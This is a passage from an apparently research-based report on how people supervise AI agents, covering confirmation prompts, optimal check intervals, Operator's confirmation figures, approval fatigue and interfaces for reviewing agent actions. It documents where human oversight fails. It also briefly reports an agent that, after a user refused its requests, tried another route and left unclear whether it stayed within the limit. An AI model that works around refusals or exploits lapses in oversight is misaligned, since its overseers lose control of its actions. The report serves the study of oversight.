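A presence check, which pauses the agent when no one is watching, could raise or lower detection. It lets people take a break without missing anything, which should help. But someone who would have looked only at the payment page may now have to watch the whole order and be less alert when payment comes. An experiment could test this by planting the same error in two live sessions and turning on the presence check in only one.

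### Stopping at chosen points

Instead of relying on people to watch continuously, the agent can stop and ask them to confirm an action. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. Otherwise, they mostly accepted its choices unless it did something unexpected. The request seems to bring people's attention back at the right moment, but they may still miss what is wrong with the action they examine.

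*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied where to put such stops. Six of the eight people in the preliminary study said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes with stops along the way and sometimes with only a check at the end. They finished 13.5% faster with the stops, and 39 of them preferred having them. These results measure time and preference, so they don't show that stops help people catch more errors. The experiment also didn't compare stops with continuous watching.

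Zhou and colleagues place stops where they minimize the expected time for a task. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes *C* seconds, each action takes *s* seconds, and a share *p* of actions are wrong. With a check after every *k* actions, checking costs *C/k* seconds per action. Each error means repeating about *k*/2 actions on average, which adds *psk*/2 seconds per action. The total is smallest when

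k = √(2C / ps)

If a check takes 20 seconds, each action takes ten seconds, and Operator gets an estimated 0.2% of actions wrong, the best interval between checks is about 43 actions. If it got 5% wrong, the best interval would be nine actions.

This calculation assumes that every check finds every error and that repeating the work repairs the damage. But if the agent sends an email to the wrong person at action 10, that can no longer be undone at action 43. Irreversible actions therefore need their own checks, however rare errors are. Operator's confirmations provided such checks.

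### What OpenAI's confirmation figures measure

In January 2025, OpenAI reported a 90% cut in risk and said that Operator asked users in 92% of the cases where it was required to. Neither figure measures how well users judged Operator's requests.

The 92% is a recall figure, so it counts only the cases where the agent should have asked. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users might soon stop reading the requests. To judge how tiring Operator's requests were, we would also need to know how often it asked unnecessarily.

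A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user says no. If the agent asks about a share *r* of harmful mistakes and users reject a share *h* of these requests, confirmations prevent a share *r* × *h* of those harmful mistakes. With *r* at 92%, users would have to reject about 98% of these requests to achieve a 90% reduction. OpenAI's system card doesn't show how the 90% was calculated, so the calculation may assume that users nearly always notice the mistake.

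Later experiments make that assumption look optimistic. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
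| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

If Operator users had judged faulty requests as accurately as people given the short description did (45%), confirmations would have prevented only about 41% of harmful mistakes (0.92 × 45%). At the best interface's accuracy rate, they would have prevented 70%.

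Many of the experiment's violations depended on earlier steps, so they were harder to spot than twelve cartons of milk in an order summary. But even when the request itself revealed the violation, people using the best interface approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests. Unsafe requests were far more common in the experiment than they would be with a reliable agent, so the prevalence effect suggests that people at home would reject a smaller share of them.

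Better information seems to have made people both better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and more willing to refuse. If a refusal counts as a report, the pooled rates show sensitivity (d′) rising from 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the best interface, and bias against refusing (c) falling from 0.75 to 0.19.

### Do people approve out of habit?

Experts increasingly doubt that people can keep judging one request after another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of individual actions as "already showing strain." But people who approve most requests may still be considering each one. They may lack the information to recognize a problem, or they may want what the agent proposes.

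Yan's experiment gives little evidence that people tire within a short session. The people who judged all 18 actions approved the smallest share of overreaching ones. They spent about 8 seconds on each request, compared with about 12 seconds in the group that received ten requests.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw. Overall, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people judged every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected. But Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable.

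These sessions lasted about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, which is too short to show a habit that forms over weeks. Evidence from longer use comes mainly from software developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how they decide on permissions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

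Some developers turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents that had access to files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the action would do. The reports show that a safeguard can fail because people find it too tedious to leave on, but they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since nobody counted the sessions that went well.

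The design of the requests probably contributes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, found that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. It also describes a trade-off in which designs that interrupt people less tend to be less secure. A system that requests approval only for risky actions might avoid this trade-off, but that would depend on how well it recognized risk and whether people read the requests.

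### Summaries of the agent's work

Hossain and colleagues, one of several teams that have tried to make an agent's work easier to check, compared a log with a consequence summary that showed the same facts. This comparison, in the last two rows of their table, is the best test of whether organizing information helps. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the summary. After statistical adjustment, approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving people the facts than for organizing them. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

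In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a tool for checking a web agent's work after it has finished. In 96 recorded tasks, only about a quarter of the agent's steps contained evidence for its answer. The tool picks out the pages with that evidence and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches still in place. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and perceived effort of tasks that participants completed correctly. This result shows faster checking but not better detection, because it excludes tasks that participants got wrong.

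The tool also found only 86% of the evidence pages. An average task had 2.2 of these pages, so if the tool missed pages at random, it would miss at least one in more than a quarter of tasks. A user who looked only at the selected pages could therefore miss an error.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard for people who run several agents at once. Eight participants answered questions about recorded sessions in 90 seconds on average with 93% accuracy, compared with 145 seconds and 80% on an existing dashboard. But they were looking for specific information, such as how long the agent had spent on each activity, and had guidance on where to look, which is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned.

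A faster display can even be harmful if it makes people more confident when they miss errors, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface did.

### Ranking the remedies

Studies of people supervising agents deserve more weight than studies of people watching dots or gauges, but most of the remedies have been tested only in the latter. The table is ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

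| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping for approval with full information | Unsafe approvals were 24% with the best interface and 55% with a short description | One study, in which half of all requests were unsafe |
| Planted errors with feedback | Feedback improved detection in several experiments, even after it ended | Nobody seems to have tested planted errors in a live view |
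| A slower pace | People detected more signals at slower event rates | Agents already work slowly by laboratory standards |
| Returning control | People monitored automation better after taking over for a while | The simulated cockpit had frequent faults |
| Flagging suspicious actions | A monitor detected 89% of violations | People approved 46% of overreaching actions that a model had referred to them |
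| Rewards | Motivation reduced the decline in some studies | The benefit may be brief |
| Presence checks | No test of their effect on detection | They can't tell whether the user is reading |

Rest breaks would rank near planted errors. Helton and Russell tested them on hundreds of students, but only after a few minutes of work.
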